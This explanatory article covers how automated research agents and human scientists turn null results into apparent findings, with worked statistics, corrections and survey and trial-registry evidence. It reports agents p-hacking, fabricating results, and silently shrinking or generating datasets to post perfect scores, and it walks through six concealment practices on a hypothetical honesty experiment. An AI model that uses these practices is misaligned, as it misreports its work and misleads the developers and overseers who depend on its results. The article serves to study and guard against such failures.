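# Automated research agents and the pressure to rescue null results

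## What a null result is and how it gets rescued

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, runs them with software tools and reports the results with little human help. Scientists and companies use such agents to analyse data, do machine-learning research and work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Experiments often find nothing, whether a human or an agent runs them. Human scientists have long responded by switching to another outcome, collecting more data or repeating the study until they find something, and then reporting only that. Whether agents do this too affects how much people can trust their reports.

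A null result is an experiment that gives no good evidence of the effect the experimenter was looking for. Rescuing a null result means changing the analysis, the data or the report afterwards so that the null reads as a finding, without disclosing the change. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that publishing rewards results that look novel or statistically significant and neglects the rest, which gives human scientists a motive to rescue nulls. An agent has no career to advance, but it works for people who do, often inside software built to produce improvements.

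### An experiment that finds no gain

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer asks an agent whether a new training method makes a small language model more honest. The agent writes a plan to train the model once with the method, ask the trained model 500 test questions and the original model another 500 from the same large pool, and compare the shares of honest answers. The original model answers 300 questions honestly (60.0 percent), and the trained model answers 306 honestly (61.2 percent).

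Two equally honest models would rarely score exactly the same on different questions, so luck alone will produce some gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the method had no effect. Here it is about 0.70, so a useless method would produce a gap at least this big, in one direction or the other, in about seven experiments out of ten. (This is often misread as a 70 percent chance that the method is useless.) Researchers in the social sciences and many other fields call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists. One test of a useless method produces a false positive about one time in twenty, and each further test adds another chance, which is why the practices described below work.

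With a p-value of 0.70, this experiment was too weak to show whether the method works. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences consistent with the data, runs from 5 points worse to 7 points better. If the method really added 5 points, an experiment of this size would reach significance only a little more than one time in three. If the agent had instead put 20,000 questions to each model and found a gap of 0.1 points, the result would still be null, but the interval would run from about 0.9 points worse to 1.1 better, and the agent could fairly report that any gain is small.

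Agents sometimes fail to recognise a null result. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes agents that analysed data containing no real relationship and sometimes still answered "yes". In one case the agent's own test gave a p-value of 0.7826, but the agent returned a score of 80, a strong yes. The agent seems to have misunderstood what significance means rather than searched for a better number.

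### Six ways to turn it into a finding

Researchers call this kind of conduct a questionable research practice, meaning that it stops short of fabrication but makes a result look stronger than the evidence is. *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 of them. Six cover most of what an agent could do with the honesty experiment.

**Outcome switching** is reporting a different outcome from the one the study was designed to measure, without disclosing the change. Suppose the agent has also logged how often each model agrees with a user's false claim. The original model does so on 180 of 500 prompts and the trained model on 145 (p = 0.02). The agent then omits the 61.2 percent and writes that the study measured honesty as resistance to false claims.

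**Selective reporting** is the wider habit of leaving out whatever did not work. The agent might try the method on four small models, using the same measure of honesty for each, see a gain on one, and write about only that one. Machine learning had this problem well before agents. Komiyama and Maehara observed in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) that researchers who must show an improvement have a motive to pick the datasets that suit their algorithm.

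**Optional stopping** is checking results as data arrive and stopping when they look favourable. Adding questions is reasonable because the first test was weak, but the agent adds them a hundred at a time, recomputes the p-value after each batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. In *Big little lies*, which catalogues and simulates such strategies, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) note that a researcher with infinite resources would be certain to get a significant result eventually. The extra questions would have been harmless if the agent had fixed the new sample size in advance or corrected the threshold for the repeated looks.

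**Dropping data** can look like routine data cleaning. The agent reads through the 194 questions that the trained model got wrong, judges 40 of them ambiguous and removes them. It does not reread the original model's failures. The trained model now scores 306 out of 460, or 66.5 percent, and p is 0.04. Some of the 40 questions may really be ambiguous, and a justification for removing data is usually easy to find. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite a review that listed 39 techniques for identifying outliers.

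**Hypothesising after the results are known**, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first, without altering the data. For example, the agent sorts the questions by topic and finds a gain on medical ones. It then opens its paper with a theory of why the method should help with medicine in particular, and presents the experiment as a test of that theory.

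**A silent rerun** is repeating the same experiment until chance gives a better number and reporting only that number. Training a model involves random choices set by a number called the seed, so a new seed gives a slightly different model. Say the agent trains with five seeds and gets 61.2, 58.8, 60.4, 62.0 and 66.4 percent, an average of 61.8. Comparing only the last run with the original's 60.0 gives a p-value of 0.04. That p-value accounts for luck in the draw of questions but not in the training, so it can't show whether the gain came from the seed. Nagy and colleagues list the same trick in psychology, where a researcher reruns a randomised calculation with new seeds until the interval just excludes zero. Komiyama and Maehara mention a claimed advance in language models that was due to the choice of seeds.

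P-hacking, a broader term, means trying several analyses and reporting one because it is statistically significant. Each complete set of analysis choices (the data kept, the variables, the model, the test) is a specification, and a p-hacker searches among specifications. The labels overlap. Stefan and Schönbrodt count optional stopping as p-hacking, while Nagy and colleagues classify it as "sample curation". Stefan and Schönbrodt usefully distinguish p-hacking, which keeps the hypothesis and makes the data fit it, from HARKing, which fits the hypothesis to the data. They admit that switching to a different outcome can count as either, depending on how much the two outcomes differ in meaning.

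None of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. Nagy and colleagues removed intention from their definition during revision, and Stefan and Schönbrodt allow that p-hacking can come from motivated reasoning by people who believe their own justifications. This makes the definitions easier to apply to agents, because it is fairly easy to establish that a language model trained with five seeds, but hard to establish what it meant by doing so.

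### Exploration, debugging and fabrication

Much good research involves exactly the same computations as outcome switching. For example, an agent might train with five seeds, report all five, and add that resistance to false claims looks like a promising lead for a new experiment. That agent has done nothing wrong, because it has explored openly.

Debugging is harder to judge. Suppose the agent finds that its scoring script cut every answer off after twenty words, so admissions of doubt at the end of an answer never counted. It should fix the script and score both models again. But an agent that looks for faults only after disappointing results will fix the ones that hurt its hypothesis and leave the ones that help it. A fix is more credible if the agent can identify the fault without referring to the score, applies the fix to both models, and discloses the earlier run in its report.

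Fabrication is reporting numbers that no experiment produced. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) describe finding it in pilot runs. Some agents wrote confident reports of wholly hallucinated results, and others recited published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Nagy and colleagues do not count fraud as a questionable practice because it is clearly unacceptable.

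A rescue differs from exploration and honest debugging in that a reader of the report could not learn what the agent tried. Running five seeds passes this test if the report gives all five results, but not if it gives only one. Fabrication also fails the test, but in a rescue some run did produce the reported number. The emphasis on disclosure goes back at least to Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), whose paper *False-Positive Psychology* attributed the problem to *undisclosed* flexibility and proposed six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers as a remedy.

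Some cases are hard to classify. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two automated research systems a classification task with 20 or 30 percent of the labels secretly flipped, so accuracy should not have gone much above 80 or 70 percent. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100 percent in three of its twenty runs. It had been cutting down the supplied datasets or generating its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. The other system, Agent Laboratory, also invented a dataset in one run, according to its log for faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66 percent, below the ceiling, so the substitution did not rescue the result. The numbers came from real computations, so "fabrication" is too strong a word, but a reader would have believed that the systems had used the benchmark they were given.

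Good conduct requires more than disclosure. Nagy and colleagues reject the view, which they attribute to Wigboldus and Dotsch, that questionable practices are only a matter of transparency. One of their examples is a researcher who keeps the sample small in order to get a null result about the harms of smoking. The paper could report the sample size openly and its conclusion would still mislead. An agent working for a developer who hopes to hear that a training method does not damage honesty could do the same by testing only 50 questions. So the reader test is good for spotting rescues but is little help in judging whether the experiment was any good.

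A report can look complete while omitting most of what happened. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas and had them analyse the same data, and the agents reached divergent, often opposing conclusions. Even so, an independent AI review of their methods passed 86 percent of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78 percent. Checking a report requires a run log, which records every experiment the agent started, including the failed and discarded ones.

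### Where in an agent's loop it can happen

Luo and colleagues divide the work of most automated research systems into generating a hypothesis, executing experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. To trace a null result through the middle stages, it helps to separate the roles of the model, the harness and the person who wrote the instructions. The harness is the software that gives the agent its tools, scores its work and selects what goes forward.

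| Step | The honesty experiment | How a null can become a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent turns the request into a hypothesis, an outcome and a plan | The person asks for a gain; the model rewrites the hypothesis once results are in |
| Code | It writes the training and scoring scripts | The model substitutes a smaller or easier set of questions |
| Run | It trains and questions the models | The model adds seeds or batches until the score improves |
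| Score | Agent or harness computes the result and rates the run | The model misreads the p-value or tries other tests; the harness rates runs by their test scores |
| Select | The harness chooses which run to build on or report | The harness forwards the luckiest of many runs |
| Write | The agent drafts the paper | The model leaves out the failures; the person asks for a more favourable reading |

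The harness is the least obvious source of rescued nulls. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and asked each system's selection mechanism to choose one. Then they reversed the scores on the test data but left the training and validation scores, which a researcher may properly use for choosing, unchanged. A sound mechanism would have kept choosing the same experiment. The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked experiment in 82 percent of trials before the reversal and 31.5 percent after it. It never picked the bottom-ranked one before the reversal, but did so in 49 percent of trials once that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory shifted less, from 78.5 to 43.5 percent for the top-ranked experiment. These experiments were not nulls, but a mechanism that behaves this way, given twenty useless variants of the honesty training, would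 tend to select whichever one scored best by chance. If the model that writes the paper receives only that run, it can describe the run accurately and still produce a report that fails the reader test.

The evidence on the model itself is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* traces the vast majority of agents' false "yes" answers to misunderstanding significance or to trying several statistical models and choosing the most significant, which is ordinary p-hacking. Luo and colleagues tested for a related habit, reporting whichever metric came out better, and found no evidence of it. Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended heavily on which one the task description listed first, which is arbitrary but not self-serving. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100 percent of their analyses in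 another.

Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed in their simulations that researchers do not automate the search for a significant result, know only a few methods for each step, and soon run out of analyses they could plausibly defend. This assumption fails for agents, which can use a script to loop through hundreds of specifications in the time a person takes to try three.

The person giving instructions may matter as much as either. Bertran and colleagues kept the data and the question fixed and changed only how the prompt framed the task. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference. Requests that encourage p-hacking also occur at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation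 at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days. One user told the agent that the result would be significant without a certain date and asked it to look for valid reasons to exclude that date.

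## How repeated tries turn noise into findings

Outcome switching, optional stopping and silent reruns all give a useless method extra chances to look good. Suppose the agent in the honesty experiment compares two equally honest models on k different measures, with fresh questions each time so that the results are independent. At the 5 percent level, each test has a 95 percent chance of showing no significant difference, and the chance that all k tests show none is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, or 23 percent for five tests and 64 percent for twenty.

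In half of these false positives, the model appears less honest. An agent that can use only improvements has a 2.5 percent chance of getting a usable false positive from one test, 12 percent from five tests and 40 percent from twenty. The figures below count both directions, as is usual in the literature.

Optional stopping inflates the error rate more slowly, because each look at accumulating data reuses everything from the looks before it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the rates for equally spaced looks, each at the 5 percent level:

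| Number of tries | At least one false positive, independent tests | At least one false positive, looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

If the agent checked the comparison after every 100 questions, up to 500, and stopped at the first significant result, a useless method would pass about 14 percent of the time. Checking does no harm if the results don't affect when the agent stops, but ignoring them is hard. A 1976 paper on trial design, *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, remarks that only someone with "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records" could supervise a long trial without looking at the results.

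Combining practices raises the false positive rate further. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 observations in each group. Choosing among two correlated outcomes and their average produced a false positive 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for three independent tests. The rate was 7.7 percent when researchers could add ten observations per group after a nonsignificant first test, 11.7 percent when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6 percent when they could drop one of three conditions. Combining all four practices raised it to 60.7 percent.

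They also ran a real experiment, which appeared to show that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). The short report left out a third song, most of the questions they had asked, and the fact that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It mentioned adjusting for the age of each student's father, but not that p was 0.33 without the adjustment.

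### The best of several reruns

A silent rerun inflates the size of the reported gain as well as its significance. Suppose an agent makes n reruns with the same true score μ, and luck shifts each one independently along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n standard normal draws falls below x only if all n do, which happens with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Averaging over that distribution gives an expected best score of μ + m(n)σ, where

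m(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

and φ is the height of the curve. Numerically, m(n) is about 1.16 for five reruns, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

In the honesty experiment, the measured score of a model whose true score is 60 percent will vary across sets of 500 questions with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. If the method has no effect and each rerun gets fresh questions, the best of five runs will score 62.5 percent on average, the best of ten 63.4 and the best of a hundred 65.5. Random variation in training adds to this. The five seeds in the earlier example had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so the best of five would on average score 3.3 points above the average run.

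The inflation grows slowly with the number of reruns. In the version without training luck, even a thousand reruns would add only about 7 points, so a reported gain of 20 points would need another explanation. A bigger test also reduces the inflation. With 20,000 questions per run, the best of a hundred runs would gain only 0.9 points from luck in the questions. The false-positive rate would not improve, though, because the significance threshold shrinks along with the noise. Five independent tests with 20,000 questions each still produce at least one false positive 23 percent of the time.

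Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this gap the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They distinguish which candidate happened to do best on the questions used for selection from how well the whole search and selection procedure would do on new questions. A single best score tends to blur the two, and a developer who plans to use the training method needs to know the second.

### When every run faces the same test

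The best-of-n calculation assumes that chance affects each rerun independently. In machine learning, an agent more often scores every run on the same fixed test set, which violates that assumption.

If the agent changes only the seed, every run is scored on the same 500 questions. An easy set raises all the scores, so picking the best run gains nothing from that shared increase. When the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the best of five gains 1.3 points instead of 2.5. However, if all five runs beat the original model because the same questions happened to favor them, they do not count as five separate confirmations.

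The more serious problem comes when the agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. It might see that the model failed on questions about medicine, add medical training data and test again on the same questions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that later candidates then depend on the test set, whereas standard tests assume that they do not. Counting the tests the agent ran is no longer enough, because a guarantee has to cover every history of results the agent could have seen. Even if the agent learns only whether each candidate passed, there are 2^9, or 512, possible histories after nine rounds, and each could have led to a different tenth candidate.

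To measure the harm from repeated tries, Sun and colleagues had a small language model try to improve a classifier over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, all scored on the same 2,000 test examples. When the harness always adopted the proposal with the largest measured gain, 75 of the changes it adopted across 30 runs, nearly one in five, did not help on separate data. The final systems really had improved, though, by 7.0 points on average, and the reused test overstated the gain by only about 0.4 points.

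Evidence from larger test sets is even more reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents based on Claude search for better models on eight datasets, sometimes for several hundred rounds. Scores on the reused data closely tracked scores on data the agents never saw. They attribute this to the simplicity of good strategies, which another agent could usually reproduce from a description of 32 tokens (word fragments). The agents did overfit when the prompt told them to maximise the score at all costs and they could read the individual validation examples. Under those conditions, the score on the reused data was more than 10 percent better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

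Both experiments looked for an effect that existed. An error of 0.4 points hardly matters when a real gain of 7 points is available, but if the method does nothing, any gain it appears to produce is entirely error. Both experiments also used test sets at least four times as large as the honesty experiment's 500 questions.

### What share of findings are true

A false-positive rate describes what happens when a method is useless. Someone reading a report of success needs to know how often such reports are right, which also depends on how many of the tested ideas work. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for this. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, α is the false-positive rate and power is the chance of detecting a real effect, then

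share of findings that are true = (power × π) / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers 1,000 tests, 100 of which involve real effects. With 80 percent power, 80 of those 100 tests are significant, as are 45 of the other 900, so 64 percent of the 125 significant findings are true. If five tries per idea raise the false-positive rate from 5 to 23 percent, false positives increase from 45 to 204 and the share of findings that are true falls to 28 percent.

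That figure slightly understates the value of repeated tries, because they also find real effects that one test would miss. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (2020) makes this point about optional stopping. Ioannidis's version of the formula for several independent studies gives 33 percent for five tries at 80 percent power. The extra tries recover the 20 missing effects but add about eight new false findings for each one.

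| What happens to each idea | False findings from 900 useless ideas | Share true if power stays at 80% | Share true if all 100 real effects turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 64% | not applicable |
| Five looks at accumulating data | 126 | 39% | 44% |
| Five independent tests | 204 | 28% | 33% |
| All four practices that Simmons and colleagues simulated | 546 | 13% | 15% |

Ioannidis also models rescues directly, using a term u for the share of would-be nulls that are reported as findings because of bias. If an agent rescues one null in five, 4 of the 20 missed effects and 171 of the 855 correct nulls become findings. That brings the totals to 84 true findings and 216 false ones, so the share of true findings is again 28 percent.

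These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If half of the tested ideas worked and power stayed at 80 percent, five tries would lower the share of significant findings that are true only from 94 to 78 percent. But the original honesty experiment had only about 37 percent power to detect a 5-point gain. If one idea in ten worked, fewer than half of the significant results from such experiments would be true, even if nobody tried to rescue a null result. In a reply to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) accept that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's proof of the title partly circular, because no study in his model can provide more than modest evidence. Since nobody knows π for the ideas agents test, the formula is best used to compare one way of working with another.

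### One test can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the error rate can rise just as much when a researcher runs one test in good faith as when an agent runs several and hides some. This can happen if different data would have led the researcher to run a different test.

Suppose the honesty questions cover twenty topics of equal size. The agent looks at the raw scores, notices that the largest difference is in medicine, thinks of a sensible reason for it and runs a single significance test on the medical questions. If the largest difference had been in law, it would have tested law instead. The test therefore comes out significant whenever the largest of the twenty differences is big enough. The false-positive rate is 64 percent, the same as if the agent had run all twenty tests and reported the best, even though its run log would contain only one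 test.

The choices along the way can be reasonable. Gelman and Loken describe a study reporting that the link between men's arm size and their opposition to redistributing wealth was stronger among men of higher social status. For the American participants, the result was not significant on the full survey scale, but it became significant after the researchers removed two items that correlated poorly with the rest. Unreliable items are a fair reason to shorten a scale, but the researchers might never have looked for them if the full scale had given a significant result.

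Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they would have run on data they never saw. Nobody can check what a human researcher would have done, but a developer can reset an agent, give it data with the labels shuffled and see which test it picks. Repeating this a few hundred times would measure the false-positive rate of the agent's whole procedure, including the analyses it did not run on the real data. Preregistration deals with the same problem by fixing the analysis before the data arrive.

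### When another try costs almost nothing

This mathematics is not new, but researchers used to be protected by the time and work each try took. Studies in which many human teams analyse the same data take months or years to coordinate, and two well-known ones involved 29 and 73 teams. Bertran and colleagues got 4,946 analyses from agents, with a limit of one hour each. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, imagines a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If all of them are false, about a hundred will still be statistically significant.

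A stricter p-value threshold gives less protection now that agents can run so many analyses. Colquhoun recommends p ≤ 0.001 for anyone who wants to keep false discoveries below 5 percent. Someone who tries twenty independent analyses of pure noise has a 2 percent chance of reaching that threshold at least once, but an agent that tries a thousand has a 63 percent chance. A p-value of 0.001 is therefore weak evidence when the number of tests is unknown, even though it would be strong evidence from one planned test.

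An agent searching real data can also exploit more than chance, because different specifications can give systematically different answers. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* describes two agents that analysed the same American health survey under instructions to make only defensible choices. One had to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and it did (p = 0.0006). The other had to find no relationship and got p = 0.855.

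Easy reruns are also useful if the agent reports all of them. The best of a hundred runs on fresh questions overstates the honesty score by 5.5 points, while the average of all hundred has a standard error of only 0.2 points.

### Corrections and confirmation

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs p < 0.01 if there are five and p < 0.0025 if there are twenty. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, but it reduces power. In the honesty experiment, correcting for five tests would cut the chance of detecting a real 5-point gain from about 37 to 17 percent. Colquhoun considers Bonferroni too harsh and generally prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false.

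The number of hypotheses an agent will test is rarely known in advance. Sargsyan's software therefore uses a method called LORD, which starts with a limited allowance for error. Each test uses up some of the allowance and each discovery restores some, and the program cannot run a test without making the deduction. In one illustration, a result with p = 0.048 fails because the threshold at that point is 0.0025. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1 percent of discoveries were false, compared with 41 percent when every test used the 5 percent level.

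All of these corrections require an accurate count of attempts. Simmons and colleagues rejected them as a solution for human research because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding, and because choosing a correction gives researchers one more thing to adjust. Forking paths make counting even harder, since the count has to include tests that nobody ran.

Sequential tests deal with optional stopping by setting a stricter threshold for each look at the data. Pocock's rule requires p < 0.0158 at every one of five looks, or p < 0.0106 at every one of ten. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial reached p < 0.05 at the fifth look but not p < 0.0158, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes an alternative by O'Brien and Fleming, with a much stricter threshold at early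 looks and a looser one at later looks.

Pocock's rule works only if the researcher fixes the number of looks at the data beforehand. *PACE* (2026), a test designed for agents that modify themselves, removes this requirement because it stays valid whenever the agent stops. But it limits the error for each candidate separately, so an agent that tests twenty candidates still has twenty chances of a false positive. An agent could also defeat any sequential test by abandoning an unpromising sample and starting again without mentioning it.

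For a reused test set, Sun and colleagues propose telling the agent only whether each candidate passed, and setting thresholds that cover every possible history of passes and failures. In their experiment, this produced no false promotions and a real gain of 7.0 points. A Bonferroni correction also produced no false promotions, but gained only 2.4 points with 2,000 test examples. With 10,000 examples it gained 6.9 points, so too little data explains much of the shortfall.

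A confirmation run works even if nobody counted the earlier attempts. The agent chooses one method, one outcome and one analysis, then runs the experiment again on new data. A useless method has a 5 percent chance of passing, however many tries came before. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007), a reply to Ioannidis, shows that replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the example with five tries per idea, about 100 true and 204 false findings reached significance. A single new test of each, with 80 percent power, would confirm about 80 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, raising the share of true findings from 33 to 89 percent.

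The confirmation run has to test the claim being made. Asking the lucky 66.4 percent model another set of questions would show whether that model is more honest. To find out whether the method makes models more honest, the agent must train again with several new seeds, fix their number in advance and report them all. It also needs enough data, because a real gain could easily fail a small test. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80 percent power takes about 1,500 questions for each model, before allowing for variation between training runs. The agent must also run the confirmation only once, because if it runs ten confirmations of a useless method and reports the best, it has a 40 percent chance of a false positive.

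## What surveys and trial records show about human scientists

The harm from repeated tries depends on how often researchers make them and report only the best result. The two main ways to find out how human scientists behave are to ask them and to compare what they published with what they had planned. Surveys cover every field but rely on scientists admitting what they did. Comparisons with plans are more reliable, but exist mainly for medicine and parts of the social sciences.

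### What researchers admit

For the most cited survey, from 2012, researchers asked 5,964 psychologists at major American universities whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and got 2,155 responses. To encourage honesty, they told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful a scoring algorithm judged their answers to be. In that group, 94 percent of those who finished the survey admitted at least one practice. The incentive raised admissions most for practices that are hard to defend. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27 to 35 percent, while admissions of leaving out some outcome measures rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists*, repeated the survey in Italy, where 88 percent of respondents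 admitted at least one practice.

These totals mix serious and trivial conduct. Most people who had left out outcome measures thought this was defensible, and a "yes" doesn't show whether the missing measure would have changed the paper's conclusion.

*Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) also describes a dispute about what the percentages count. Fiedler and Schwarz objected that the share of people who have ever done something is not its prevalence, because a psychologist who dropped inconvenient data once in thirty years counts the same as one who does it in every study. They multiplied the share who admit a practice by how often those people say they repeat it, and the resulting estimates were about a fifth as large. In a side study, the 2012 team had similarly let 133 conference attendees say how often they had done something, and 64 percent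 of the admissions were "once or twice" and 10 percent were "frequently".

Schneider and colleagues used both measures in a survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Austria, Croatia, the UK and the US. Each person saw nine practices from a list of 25 and estimated how many of their recent publications involved these practices. About nine in ten admitted to at least one, and the typical respondent admitted to three. The table compares some of their figures with those from 2012, though the wording of the questions differed.

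| Practice | American psychologists, ever | Danish researchers, recent publications | Researchers in four other countries, recent publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 35% | 47% | 49% |
| Deciding to collect more data after seeing the results | 58% | 23% | 29% |
| Reporting only what worked or fitted the hypothesis | 50% | 41% | 48% |
| Excluding data after checking how this affects the results | 43% | not asked | not asked |
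| Undisclosed p-hacking | not asked | 38% | 43% |

Taking frequency into account cut the Danish and international figures to about a third of their original size, on average across all 25 practices. If that average holds for p-hacking, about one in eight of the Danish respondents' recent papers involved it. This is probably as close as a survey can get to the share of papers affected, which is the figure a reader most needs. But the estimate depends on the memory and candour of the 22 percent of Danish researchers who completed the questionnaire. In the other countries, only 4 percent did.

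The most common practice in both groups was reporting a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect, which occurred in about one in four recent publications. The agent in the original honesty experiment would be doing the same if it reported that the training method makes no difference, which is the opposite of rescuing a null result.

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity used a stricter threshold. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, asked researchers in all fields about the previous three years, and counted a practice only if the respondent rated its frequency at 5 or more on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Of 6,813 respondents, 51.3 percent reported at least one of eleven practices that often. The eleven include poor supervision and careless note-taking,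 so the 51.3 percent figure does not measure how many Dutch scientists rescue null results. The most common practice, and the one closest to that subject, was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication. Overall, 17.5 percent reported doing this that often, as did 25.3 percent in the natural and engineering sciences.

To measure outright misconduct, the Dutch team used randomised response, which adds chance to the answers so that no single answer reveals what a person did. They estimated that 8.3 percent of researchers had fabricated or falsified something in three years. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found that only 0.2 to 0.3 percent reported misconduct. Researchers in the two countries seem unlikely to differ that much, so the methods and the mix of people who replied probably explain a good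 part of the gap. Estimates for questionable practices vary just as widely. Schneider and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which only 12.5 percent of researchers admitted any. A single survey percentage is therefore a poor benchmark for an agent.

### Comparing plans with papers

Clinical trials allow a more direct check, because researchers are supposed to register a trial's outcomes publicly before it starts. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It counted a change against a trial only if the trial's paper didn't disclose it.

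The papers reported 76 percent of the 97 planned primary outcomes (the main results a trial sets out to measure) as primary outcomes. Only 55 percent of the 818 planned secondary outcomes appeared at all. The papers also included 365 outcomes that were not in the plans, an average of more than five per trial, without disclosing that they had been added. The team concluded that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction.

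That total includes small discrepancies. A single missing secondary outcome was enough, and the team counted each time at which a trial measured something as a separate outcome. They did not test whether the changes had turned null results into findings. They cite a systematic review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31 percent. In the eight of those studies that looked at statistical significance, switching favoured significant outcomes in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see every outcome a trial had measured. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials with a similar pattern, in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

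Newer studies suggest the problem has persisted. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 27 percent of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver medicine. The most common was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome. An agent could do the same in the honesty experiment by reporting the score from whichever point in training looked best. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that 45 of 102 primary outcomes in early COVID-19 research differed from the registered version, and that the researchers justified none of the changes.

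Readers who check a trial's registration can still miss changes to its primary outcome. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined every version of the registry entries for 292 German trials. Researchers had changed the primary outcome after the trial started in 55 percent of the trials, and had made a major change in 23 percent. In 41 trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry and only older versions showed the change, so an editable registration is weak evidence of the original plan unless its earlier versions are kept.

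Goldacre and colleagues also sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", since original plans can turn out to be wrong. This is true, but the guidelines the team applied allow researchers to change a plan as long as they say so. The *New England Journal* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

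In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 groups of trial researchers. Some said that they had not meant to manipulate anything, or that the main results would have been the same anyway. Others pointed to a different document that contained the outcomes they had reported. For one trial, the team found three conflicting sets of "pre-specified" outcomes from the same period, which would let researchers choose among them after seeing the results.

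### Null results that nobody wrote up

A researcher can also leave a null result unpublished, which biases the literature much as a silent rerun biases a single paper. Measuring this requires a list of studies that includes the unpublished ones. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, used the records of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Among 221 studies, those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Only 20 percent of the null studies were published, as Time reported. Most of the unpublished null studies were therefore never written up.

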